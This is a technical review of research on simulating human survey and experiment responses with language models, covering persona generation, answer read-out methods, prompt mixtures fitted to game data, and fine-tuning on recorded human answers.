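In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. These two errors probably affect mostly different questions, because large groups can't differ much when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

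The direction of the error may depend on the model, which could explain why Verasight, using a different system, found party groups moving towards an even split rather than exaggerated differences. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, base models made the differences between groups too small and post-trained models made them too large. Shrinking the gaps between groups would therefore help some simulations and harm others, so researchers have to measure the gaps before choosing a correction. More information about each person does not necessarily solve the problem, since *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found stereotyping in twins that had hundreds of a person's answers.

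The large errors for Republicans may arise because the training text contains less writing by ordinary Republicans, or because assistant training made some of their views less likely as answers. People with unusual combinations of traits are even harder to simulate. Models do much worse for Black Republicans, for example, than for more common groups. Simulation would be most useful as a replacement for respondents who are hard to reach, but that use therefore has the least support.

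Elections give a cleaner test because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin between the two parties in 14 races. The typical error (root mean squared) was 8.3 points for simulated data and 6.4 for polling averages. The gap is small, and 14 races are too few to measure it precisely.

### Outside the United States

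Most of this evidence is American. Some of the best results from elsewhere come from Chile. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* reports that in a 2025 study there, more than 90% of the simulated answers to questions about trust were right, with the highest agreement for people aged 45 to 59, but accuracy varied considerably between other questions and between demographic groups. The result on trust is less impressive if always choosing the most common answer would have been right nearly as often.

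Including a persona from each of 177 countries does not show that a simulation represents those countries accurately, because the model may still give every persona much the same answers as it would give an American one. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that models often fall back on the views of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

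A researcher has to keep the models and prompts the same for both countries to find out whether a model does worse for one than the other. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research* does this for the United States and Egypt, with 600 real participants and 18 simulated datasets, one for each combination of country, model and level of detail in the prompt. A useful baseline would be the real answers from the other country. If real Americans' answers predict real Egyptians' answers as well as the simulated Egyptians do, the simulation has added no information about Egypt.

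A researcher simulating Egyptians must also choose whether to ask the questions in Arabic, as the survey did, or in English, in which the model may be more capable. Any difference between the two sets of answers could come from the translation or from the views that the model associates with each language. Only human data from Egypt can show which set is closer to Egyptians' real answers.

### Samples that agree with themselves

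A simulated sample can look reliable because it gives the same results each time. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested this with a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), published on their research network's blog, describes the test. The researchers repeated the survey in three weekly waves and collected three human samples through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The data contained 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

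The researchers compared three ways of generating respondents. Batch generation produced many from a single prompt, while iterative generation produced them one after another. The two-stage method first created a varied set of personas, then expanded it into a larger sample. The table shows the average pass rate on tests of whether repeated waves gave consistent results.

| Sample | Consistency between waves |
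|---|---|
| Batch generation | 0.59 |
| Iterative generation | 0.75 |
| Two-stage generation | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The two-stage samples were thus almost as consistent as the human ones. But average agreement with people's answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every simulated condition, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were the most repeatable results. Relationships between variables and opinions of particular products were less repeatable, although market researchers often want to know about them.

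Prolific participants are not a random sample of consumers, so some of the disagreement could reflect who took part. Even so, a method can make a simulation more repeatable without bringing it much closer to people.

The difference is one of bias and variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance ÷ n

where n is the number of independent respondents. Adding agents reduces only the second term. 50+1, a site that collects election polls, leaves simulated ones out partly for this reason. Verasight's twins fit this account. Going from 500 agents to 5,000 lowered their average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so nearly all of it was bias. The usual margin of error, calculated from the number of respondents, would therefore make a large simulated sample look far more accurate than it is.

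### Comparing ways of building personas

Better personas might help if more agents don't. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of building personas on their benchmark, SP-ABCBench, which has 30 tests based on 15 studies of how people deal with online security and privacy. They drew the personas' age, sex, education and income to match the participants in those studies. Four tests concern attitudes, 11 concern behaviour, and 15 check whether attitudes, intentions and demographics are related as they are in people. One of the behaviour tests is based on the odd finding that people disclose more sensitive information when they have explicit control over which of their answers will be published.

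The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. No single way of building personas was best for everything. "Scenario-primed" personas substantially improved scores for behaviour, but their effect on scores for attitudes and relationships varied by model. Prompts that described how people with limited attention weigh privacy against convenience helped with all four kinds of persona.

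The scores need careful reading. For attitudes, a simulated average that is a full standard deviation away from the human one still scores 50. For behaviour, the score depends on r, the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by its rate in the other. When r is above 1, meaning that the effect has the right direction, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100)

with r capped at 100. A simulation in which the treatment does nothing has r = 1 and scores 50. If 70% of agents disclose something on a casual website and 50% do so on a formal one, r is 1.4 and the score is 54, even if people behave in exactly the same way. Li and colleagues report scores above 95 on some behaviour tests, which by this formula require a ratio of at least 63. The formula contains no human effect size, so a high score shows a strong effect in the right direction and may reflect an exaggerated one. The finding that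 scenario-primed personas improve behaviour therefore needs a check against the size of the human effects.

### Covering rare types

All the methods so far try to give each type of person its real share of the population, so rare types are also rare in the simulation. If one customer in a thousand would react dangerously to a product, a representative sample of 500 agents will probably include no such customer.

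Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore aim for "support coverage", a population that includes every kind of attitude, however uncommon. Their persona generator is a program that takes a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", and a few scales on which people could differ, such as budget. A model first places each persona on each scale, taking the earlier personas into account, and then expands all of them into full descriptions at the same time.

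The researchers started with three simple versions of the program and used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model edit code and keeps the best results, to improve them over 500 rounds. To score a version, they had it create 25 personas for each questionnaire in a set, and agents with these personas answered on five-point scales. They averaged each agent's answers to find its position on each dimension the questionnaire measured. Populations scored higher on six measures if these positions were spread widely, with no large gaps or near-duplicates.

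The resulting generators beat all four alternatives on every measure on ten questionnaires that AlphaEvolve had not used. The alternatives included a sample from Nemotron Personas, a collection based on American demographic statistics, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity in a single pass.

Paglieri and colleagues also report that their populations matched the distribution of real human traits better than personas designed to reflect human statistics. This could happen if those personas' answers vary too little. An even spread from 1 to 5 has a standard deviation of 1.15. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the personas' answers only 0.5, the even spread is too wide but still closer to the human value. The advantage could disappear against personas without this flattening.

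Researchers can't use personas chosen for coverage to estimate how common an attitude or behavior is in a real population. If a fifth of the personas refuse to use a product, the share of real customers who would refuse could be much higher or lower. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a researcher can resample the personas afterwards to match a real population, but that requires human data on the relevant attitudes, which may be what the simulation was supposed to provide.

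Resampling or weighting also wastes most of a small set. Suppose 25 personas are spread evenly over five attitudes, held by 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of people. Five personas then carry 60% of the weight. With weights that add up to 1, the effective sample size is

n_eff = 1 ÷ Σ wᵢ²

which here is about 11.5, less than half of the original 25.

A generator built to cover the full range of human attitudes may also invent people who don't exist. Nobody knows that full range, so Paglieri and colleagues measure coverage of all possible scores on the questionnaire, including combinations that perhaps no real person has. Gemma 3 27B both wrote the personas and answered as them, so the same descriptions might not produce as wide a spread with another model. A few impossible customers do little harm when a developer is looking for ways a product could fail, because the developer can judge whether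 each failure could really happen. But the developer still needs a sample of real customers to estimate how often it would happen.

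## Writing instructions fitted to human data and reading out the answers

Once a researcher has a model and a set of personas, they still have to decide what further instructions to give the agents and how to turn their output into data. The same model with the same personas can look nearly useless or fairly accurate depending on how the researcher reads out its answers.

### Four ways to read out an answer

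Suppose a persona describes a 50-year-old nurse, and 60% of the real people who fit the description support a new tax. The most direct way to read out the agents' answers is to sample one from each agent and count them. If the model gives each answer the right probability, about 600 of 1,000 agents with this persona will support the tax. But an assistant model may choose the more likely answer nearly every time, so that almost all 1,000 support it.

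Researchers can also read the model's token probabilities directly and, for each answer, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. In a question about the 2016 American election, "Don", "donald" and "Tru" would all count towards Donald Trump. One run gives the whole distribution, without sampling noise. But some companies reveal only the 20 most likely tokens. An assistant may also begin its reply with "My answer is", so the first token doesn't show its choice. Researchers can put those opening words into the prompt, or allow only tokens that begin a valid answer.

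A third method is to ask the model to state a distribution, such as 60% for and 40% against. The model can do this for a whole group at once, or for each persona separately, in which case the researcher averages the results. The last method is to let the agent reply in its own words and then convert the text into a rating.

If the model states a distribution of answers for each question separately, the distributions can't show whether the nurses who support the tax are also the ones who want more spending on hospitals. A researcher who wants to study such relationships needs agents that answer several questions in a row, with their earlier answers still in the prompt.

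### Which method suits which model

Sampling and token probabilities suit base models, which learn to give each continuation roughly the probability it has in human text. Assistants usually do better when asked to state percentages, as they did on SimBench, because post-training distorts their own answers more than their knowledge of how people's opinions are divided.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of these methods on ten assistant and reasoning models, generating 32 million answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. Stated distributions were generally best at matching the answers of groups, such as women or the residents of one state. For votes in the 2025 German election, stated distributions lowered the total variation distance (TVD) by about 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities. For the 2016 American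 election, the improvement was only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

On most of the surveys, the best way to predict each person's own answer was to make the model choose one option from a fixed list. Having the model reason before answering did not consistently help with either task.

Token probabilities also depended heavily on the question's format. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in two orders, with and without letters in front of them, and measured how well the answers agreed. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated distributions and 0.74 with a choice from a fixed list. Researchers who use token probabilities should therefore at least average over several orders of the options.

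The study covered many answers, but it included no base models, and its prompts asked the model to predict a person's answer as a political scientist would. The same eight methods might give different results with an assistant asked to play the person.

### Turning free text into a rating

Many surveys ask for a rating from 1 to 5, and assistants often use such scales badly. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on buying intentions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to play consumers and rate how likely they were to buy a product, it usually answered 3, while most real consumers answered 4 or 5.

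Their alternative is semantic similarity rating. The simulated consumer first writes a short reply about whether it would buy the product. An embedding model then converts the reply into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, which range from a purchase being very unlikely to very likely. The cosine similarity γ between the reply and each statement is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. The probability of rating r is

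p(r) = (γ_r − γ_min) ÷ Σ (γ_k − γ_min)

where γ_min is the lowest of the five similarities and the sum runs over all five ratings.

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.68. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, from each leaves 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.18. Dividing these by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 22%, 36% and 33%, and an average rating of 3.9. Without the subtraction, the probabilities would range only from 16% to 23%, because any two sentences about buying something have fairly similar vectors.

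The method preserves the ambiguity of a reply such as "I'd probably buy it", which one reader might rate 4 and another 5. But each set of reference statements always gives one rating a probability of zero, and even an emphatic reply is spread over several ratings. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets, which lessens the problem of zero probabilities.

They tested the method on 57 surveys, each about one personal-care product, with 9,300 participants in total. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The first column of figures shows how well the simulation recovered which products people liked more, as a percentage of an estimated human ceiling. The second is 1 minus the largest gap between the human and simulated cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

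| Method | Ranking of products | Similarity of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 5 | 82% | 0.26 |
| Free text, then rated by GPT-4o | 85% | 0.72 |
| Free text, then semantic similarity | 90% | 0.88 |

The 90% is a share of human test-retest reliability, although no participants took a survey twice. Instead, the researchers randomly split each survey's participants into halves, correlated the halves' average ratings across products, and repeated this 2,000 times to estimate how well a new survey would agree with the old one. The correlation between simulated and human averages was 0.72, which is 90% of that estimate.

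A simulation can also exceed this ceiling, because both halves contain sampling noise. If the halves correlated at 0.64, a simulation that gave every product's true average would correlate with either half at √0.64 = 0.8, which is 125% of the ceiling.

Semantic similarity rating improved the distributions more reliably than the ranking of products. When GPT-4o received only a text description of each product, direct ratings reached about 90% of the ceiling for ranking, and semantic similarity rating reached about 83%. Simulated answers can also match the human distribution while ranking the products poorly. When the prompt left out demographics, Gemini 2.0 Flash's similarity to the human distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 91% to 16%. Its simulated consumers liked products about as much as real ones do, but hardly distinguished popular products from unpopular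 ones.

There is still good evidence that the full method picked up something about the products. Maier and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on half of the surveys, using demographics and facts such as the price tier, and it reached only 65% of the ceiling on the other half. But they had adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so the full method may do worse on new ones.

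*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports a separate test with 69 cases from eight domains, in which writing the statements in natural instead of formal language raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Semantic similarity gave exactly the right rating in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o as raters. The language models' ratings had about a quarter as much variance as those from semantic similarity, which the paper describes as false precision. But the greater variance of semantic similarity could also come from its errors, and only a comparison with human ratings can show which spread is right.

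All the products in the 57 surveys were hypothetical, so the study could not test whether anyone would buy them. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that people tend to overstate what they would pay. A simulation that perfectly reproduced stated intentions would reproduce this overstatement too. To test whether a simulation predicts purchases, a company would have to simulate survey responses before a product's launch and compare them with later sales.

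### Prompts that fit by accident

A better read-out can't help much if the agents make the wrong choices. One remedy is to try different instructions until the agents reproduce some human data. This risks overfitting, because with enough attempts some prompt will match almost any set of answers.

In *General Social Agents*, Benjamin Manning and John Horton illustrate the problem with invented data from a dictator game with 20 dollars. Eight people give 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 dollars. An agent instructed to choose randomly between 6 and 9 would match them very well, but an agent that is "self-interested but fair" might match them equally well. Testing the two prompts on other players of the same game wouldn't distinguish between them.

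A dictator game with 5 dollars shows the difference between the two prompts. The first calls for gifts larger than the whole sum. The second can still produce gifts of 1 or 2 dollars, which is what people give in the example, because it describes a reason for the choice that also applies to games with other amounts.

Manning and Horton turn this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a theory that should explain behaviour in both the known games and the new ones, and write candidate prompts based on it.
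2. Find the mixture of prompts that best reproduces human data from one game.
3. Test the same mixture on a related game with different rules, for which human data also exist.
4. If it passes, use it to predict games that nobody has played.

In the second step, each prompt i produces a distribution Qᵢ over the possible choices, and the researcher looks for weights wᵢ that bring the blend Σ wᵢQᵢ as close as possible to the human distribution. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

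### Level-k reasoning and the 11–20 game

Their main test uses a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The safest request is 20, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player makes the obvious choice, and a player at each higher level k makes the best response to level k − 1. In this game, a request of 20 − k suggests level k.

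The table compares the requests of 108 students in the original experiment with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution to the game.

| Request | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 4–9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Students | 20% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

About three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Without further instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of runs. Against these students, 19 would have earned an average of 19 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.2 shekels. The best request was 17, which would have earned 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23.

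### Fitting a mixture

To see how the weights work in a smaller example with invented numbers, suppose people only ask for 17, 18 or 19 and the researcher has two prompts.

| | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: thinks one step ahead | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Prompt B: thinks several steps ahead | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If prompt A has weight w, the share asking for 19 is 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w). This equals 0.3 when w is one third, and the same weight also gives the right shares for 17 and 18. The researcher therefore runs one agent with prompt A for every two with prompt B.

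When the rules change, the agents' answers change too. Agents with prompt A now split evenly between 19 and 20, and those with prompt B split evenly between 18 and 19. The researcher keeps the same mixture of reasoning styles, one third prompt A and two thirds prompt B, which gives a prediction of 33% for 18, 50% for 19 and 17% for 20.

Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts. Most described an agent that varies between certain levels of reasoning, and in one they told the agent to be *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. When they fitted a blend of the prompts to the 108 students' answers, 47% of the weight went to an agent that varies between levels 1 and 3, 34% to one that varies between levels 0 and 5, and none to *Homo economicus*. The weights don't measure how many people reason in each way, because the prompts overlap and a different blend could produce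 similar answers.

They measured the remaining error as the KL divergence between people's choices and the agents', which is large when agents rarely make a choice that people often make. The mixture lowered the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3.

It also passed the test on two variants from the original experiment. In one, any request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so undercutting the other player costs the same no matter how low the request is. In the other, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. The divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in the first variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the second.

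Prompts without a relevant theory failed in two ways. Fitting a set of historical figures put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar, but the divergence in the original game was still 2.16. A set of agents that each always picked one number fitted that game perfectly, but these agents couldn't respond to new rules and did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o on both variants.

### Predicting games that nobody had played

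Manning and Horton then designed four new games. Three adapted the earlier versions to numbers from 1 to 10, and the fourth used numbers from 1 to 7. They registered the agents' predictions before 955 people played. Compared with uninstructed GPT-4o, the mixture cut the KL divergence by 53% to 73%. In two of the games, it predicted the new players better than the original students' choices did.

These games closely resembled the original, so the researchers ran a larger test. They defined 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some games, the players compete for the bonus, while in others they can win it together, for instance by choosing the same number. The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. Because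 the researchers drew the games at random, the average result is a fair estimate for all 883,320.

The mixture, with its weights unchanged, assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did. This ratio is a geometric average, calculated from the difference in log-likelihood. The mixture also assigned those choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model, an established relative of the level-k model, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. The researchers blended 20% random play into the agents' and Nash equilibrium's predictions before scoring them, so that a single unexpected choice would not make a score infinitely bad. The mixture remained ahead with other amounts of random play.

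However, the mixture was only 1.22 times better than a uniform guess. In a game with ten options, this is like assigning a probability of about 12% instead of 10% to the option a person chose. The uniform guess itself beat uninstructed GPT-4o by a factor of about 1.26 (1.54 divided by 1.22), so much of the gain over GPT-4o came from replacing agents that were far too sure of one answer. The mixture did contain information about people's choices, since 53% of players chose one of its three most likely options, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

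The approach also works with numbers inside a prompt. For games about dividing money, Manning and Horton wrote scores from 1 to 10 into each agent's prompt for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff. They then searched for the scores that made three agents together best match people's choices. The average error in the share of people choosing an option fell from 0.42 to 0.20 on the six games used for fitting. On eight new games with three players and 494 participants, it fell only from 0.26 to 0.21. A control version that gave agents scores for swimming ability, passion for taxidermy and love of the television comedy *New Girl* did no better than uninstructed agents, even on the games used for fitting.

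All of these experiments used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A newer model may need less correction or a different mixture, so the weights need refitting whenever the model changes.

### Explaining the experiment and guiding the reasoning

Agents sometimes go wrong because they misunderstand the experiment. Kong and colleagues try to fix this without fitting weights to human data. Their method follows Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic account of human problem-solving, in which people first form a picture of a task and then search for a solution within it. The first step, context formation, describes the whole experimental design to the agent, including the conditions it isn't in. The second, context navigation, adds an instruction about how to reason.

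A pricing task shows why the first step can matter. In the human study, people said whether they would buy everyday products at prices from zero to twice the usual amount, and they bought less as the price rose. GPT-4o often refused free products because it treated the zero price as a mistake or a sign of a catch. When told that the experimenters had varied the prices, it accepted zero as a real price, and its purchases fell steadily as the price rose. Adding instructions about reasoning brought no clear further improvement.

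The second task is harder. A product is worth either 3.50 dollars or nothing, with equal probability, and each period of waiting costs 1 dollar. In one condition, some buyers know the product's value, so a queue is a sign of quality and an empty shop is a bad sign. Real people who don't know the value buy less in this condition when nobody is waiting, and a longer queue puts them off less than it does when there are no informed buyers.

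GPT-4o ignored the signal. It calculated the product's average value, $1.75, subtracted the cost of waiting, and bought only when the wait was one period. With context formation, it bought less from an empty shop when informed buyers were present, as people do, but it never bought after a longer wait. When also instructed to start from an initial belief and update it using what they could observe, the agents reproduced both human findings.

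The third task is a crowdfunding game in which only the inventors know whether their inventions are good. An inventor can promise investors a bonus if the project fails to attract enough money. The promise is riskier for a bad invention, so it can signal quality. Good inventions attract funding more often when inventors choose whether to offer the bonus than when the experimenters assign it at random. GPT-4o produced the opposite result until it received both kinds of help.

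Kong and colleagues repeated the three tasks with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many of the four models reproduced the human findings.

| Task | Original instructions | With context formation | With both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Queue | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Crowdfunding | 1 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only context formation in all three tasks. Apparently, stronger reasoning models can often work out how to approach a task once they understand it.

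A success in this table means that the agents reproduced the direction and statistical significance of an effect, which is a much weaker result than matching how many people made each choice. In the queue game, the effect of buying less from an empty shop was little more than a third of the human size for GPT-4o with both steps (a coefficient of −0.42, compared with −1.14 for people in the original study). The effect of being less put off by a long queue was nearly twice the human size (1.60 compared with 0.85).

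The navigation prompts also contain part of the answer. For published studies, Kong and colleagues base them on the mechanism that the original researchers proposed. An agent told to update its beliefs from an observable cue is likely to treat the queue as a cue. This helps reproduce a known result but provides little independent evidence that the mechanism is right.

In the crowdfunding game, agents had instructions to state their prior beliefs, apply Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. Few people would calculate like this while deciding where to invest a dollar. The agents got the right result in this game, but the same instructions could make them too rational in a game where people misjudge probabilities.

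Nobody yet knows the mechanism in a new experiment, so Kong and colleagues suggest asking pilot participants to think aloud, writing the navigation prompt from what they say, and revising it as results come in. Each revision is another chance to overfit, so the researcher should hold out at least one condition of the human experiment and test the final prompt on it.

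## Fine-tuning models on recorded human responses

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so that it gives more probability to the answers people gave in past studies, whereas prompting can only draw on what the model has already learned. Three projects have fine-tuned models on a large scale, using opinion polls (SubPOP), social science experiments (SocSci210) and psychology experiments (Centaur). Each fine-tuned model predicted new human data better than the original model, but the size of the gain depended on how closely the new data resembled the training data.

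### Turning a study into training text

A researcher first writes each observation as a short text that describes a person and a situation, then gives a question and the person's answer. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 29-year-old woman who has never married, is somewhat liberal and lives in a household of six. She reads about Emily, whose parents work in factories and who will attend a private university without going into debt. The question is how likely she would be to recommend that Emily study history, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the text ends with the number she chose.

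Kolluri and colleagues had an AI agent write the code that converted the original data files. The agent succeeded for 210 of 321 studies, but success meant only that the code ran and produced some output. A conversion that attached answers to the wrong treatment could have passed.

The model then processes each text up to the answer and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the human answer more likely, and repeats this for the next example. It uses only the model's errors on the answer, because learning to predict the instructions would not help the model predict people.

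Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive, so many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction:

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning that B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs only 131,072.

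### How single answers can teach a distribution

The usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

single-answer loss = −(1/n) Σ ln q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the text that precedes person i's answer, yᵢ is the answer, and q is the probability the model gives it. If the data contain only the percentages for each group, the researcher can use the KL divergence from the human distribution P to the model's distribution Q, averaged over groups and questions:

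distribution loss = Σ P(k) ln(P(k) ÷ Q(k))

Training a model on one answer at a time can teach it how often people give each answer, not just which answer is most common. Suppose 70% of people say yes to a question, 30% say no, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, the average single-answer loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

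| Model's probability of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer loss | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| Distribution loss | 0.08 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

Both losses are lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. A model that is nearly certain of "yes" does slightly better on the 70% who say yes but much worse on the 30% who say no. The two losses always differ by 0.61, an amount that depends only on the human answers, so training on either one changes the model in the same way.

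Fine-tuning on human responses works only if the training data keep the minority answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training Llama-2-7B by measuring the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and human answers to new questions. Training on each group's most common answer gave a distance of 0.163, hardly better than the 0.173 before fine-tuning. Training on 100 copies of each question, with answers in the same proportions as people gave them, reduced the distance to 0.107. Training directly on the percentages gave 0.106 and needed a hundredth as many examples.

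Single-answer training can still fail to reproduce the spread of human answers. If a model sees the same detailed personas repeatedly, it may memorise each person's answer instead of learning how answers vary among similar people. Kolluri and colleagues limited this risk by going through their data only once. Ziaei's assistant, which was also trained on survey data, produced only about half the human spread of answers.

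### SubPOP: learning from polls

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions. The training data are the 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each one, the dataset gives the distribution of answers in 22 groups, such as Republicans, Hindus or people earning less than 30,000 dollars, for a total of about 70,000 distributions. The other 133 questions are for testing and come from the GSS, which a different organisation runs. A second test set, OpinionQA, has about 500 Pew questions from surveys that were not in the training data.

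The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers for the smallest and largest of the four models. The last row is an estimate of the distance that sampling error alone would produce.

| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, before training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, before training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
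| Llama-3-70B, after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another human sample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the gap between models and humans by up to 46%. On OpinionQA, the four models' average distances from humans fell by 32% to 40%. The 46% figure is close to another of their results, that training closed 46.7% of the gap between the untrained Llama-2-7B and the human sample. The gain is large by either measure, but the best model's distance on OpinionQA is still three times that of another human sample.

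The trained model also learned how groups differ. Suh and colleagues asked it to answer as people with one level of education, then compared its answers with those of real people at every level. The further apart the two levels were, the more the answers differed, as they do between real people. The untrained model did not show this pattern. The training data covered only two of the six levels, so the model must have inferred something about the other four.

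Training helped all 22 groups by similar amounts, perhaps because each had the same number of examples. It also closed an average of 43% of the gap for groups not in the training data. The gain was smaller for Orthodox Christians (30%) and for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%), a category too mixed for the model to infer much from the groups it was trained on.

Fine-tuning can also undo much of the effect of assistant training. Before fine-tuning, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Fine-tuning brought its score to 0.109, close to the base model's. On the GSS it scored 0.148, worse than the base model's 0.121, so a base model still seems the better starting point for unfamiliar surveys.

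### SocSci210: learning from experiments

A model can't learn from polls how people react to a treatment. Kolluri and colleagues therefore built SocSci210 from 210 experiments on representative American samples, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. They trained models on this data and called them Socrates. In the hardest test, they trained on 170 studies and predicted the answers in the other 40. They gave each simulated participant the same treatment and question as the real one, then compared the distributions of answers.

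| | Wasserstein distance | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before it answers | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after supervised training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after contrastive training | 0.181 | 74.0% |

Supervised training with the single-answer loss reduced the distance by 26%, but the untrained model was no better than a uniform guess. Having the untrained model reason before answering reduced its distance by 19%. The trained model's distance was only 9% smaller than that, and 13% smaller than that of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

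The improvement was much larger for new treatments within a familiar study. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on three-quarters of the treatments and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077. It fell by 71%, to 0.063, when the training text also included a short explanation of each answer. GPT-4o mini generated these explanations from prompts that included the human answer. The explanations helped less reliably elsewhere and made the models worse on entirely new studies.

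The 71% improvement does not show that the model learned how treatments work, because some of it may come from learning the usual answer to each question. The model had already seen other people answer the same question under other treatments, and most treatments change answers only a little. If 50% of the control group and 55% of the treated group agree with a statement, a model that copies the control group is off by only 0.05. The study did not include this baseline. When the researchers held out questions instead, the distance fell by 49%.

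The trained model even beat the study's estimate of the best possible distance, 0.090, which comes from resampling the human answers. That estimate looks too high. The dataset averages about 480 answers per combination of treatment and question, and resampling that many answers to a yes-or-no question would typically shift the result by only about 0.02. Some combinations may have few answers, but the score is still weak evidence that the model had reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

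### Why the best training method depends on the score

Supervised training improved the distributions but made individual predictions less accurate, mainly because it restored the variety in the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.154 for GPT-4o, 0.195 for the Socrates version of Llama and 0.192 for people. A model whose answers vary realistically will often give the wrong answer for a particular person. In 30% of the test studies, always choosing the middle of the scale was more accurate than drawing answers at random from the real human responses.

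Contrastive training uses pairs of people who answered the same question differently. For each person, the model learns to prefer that person's answer, a, to the other person's answer, b. Kolluri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

−ln σ(β ln(p_new(a) ÷ p_old(a)) − β ln(p_new(b) ÷ p_old(b)))

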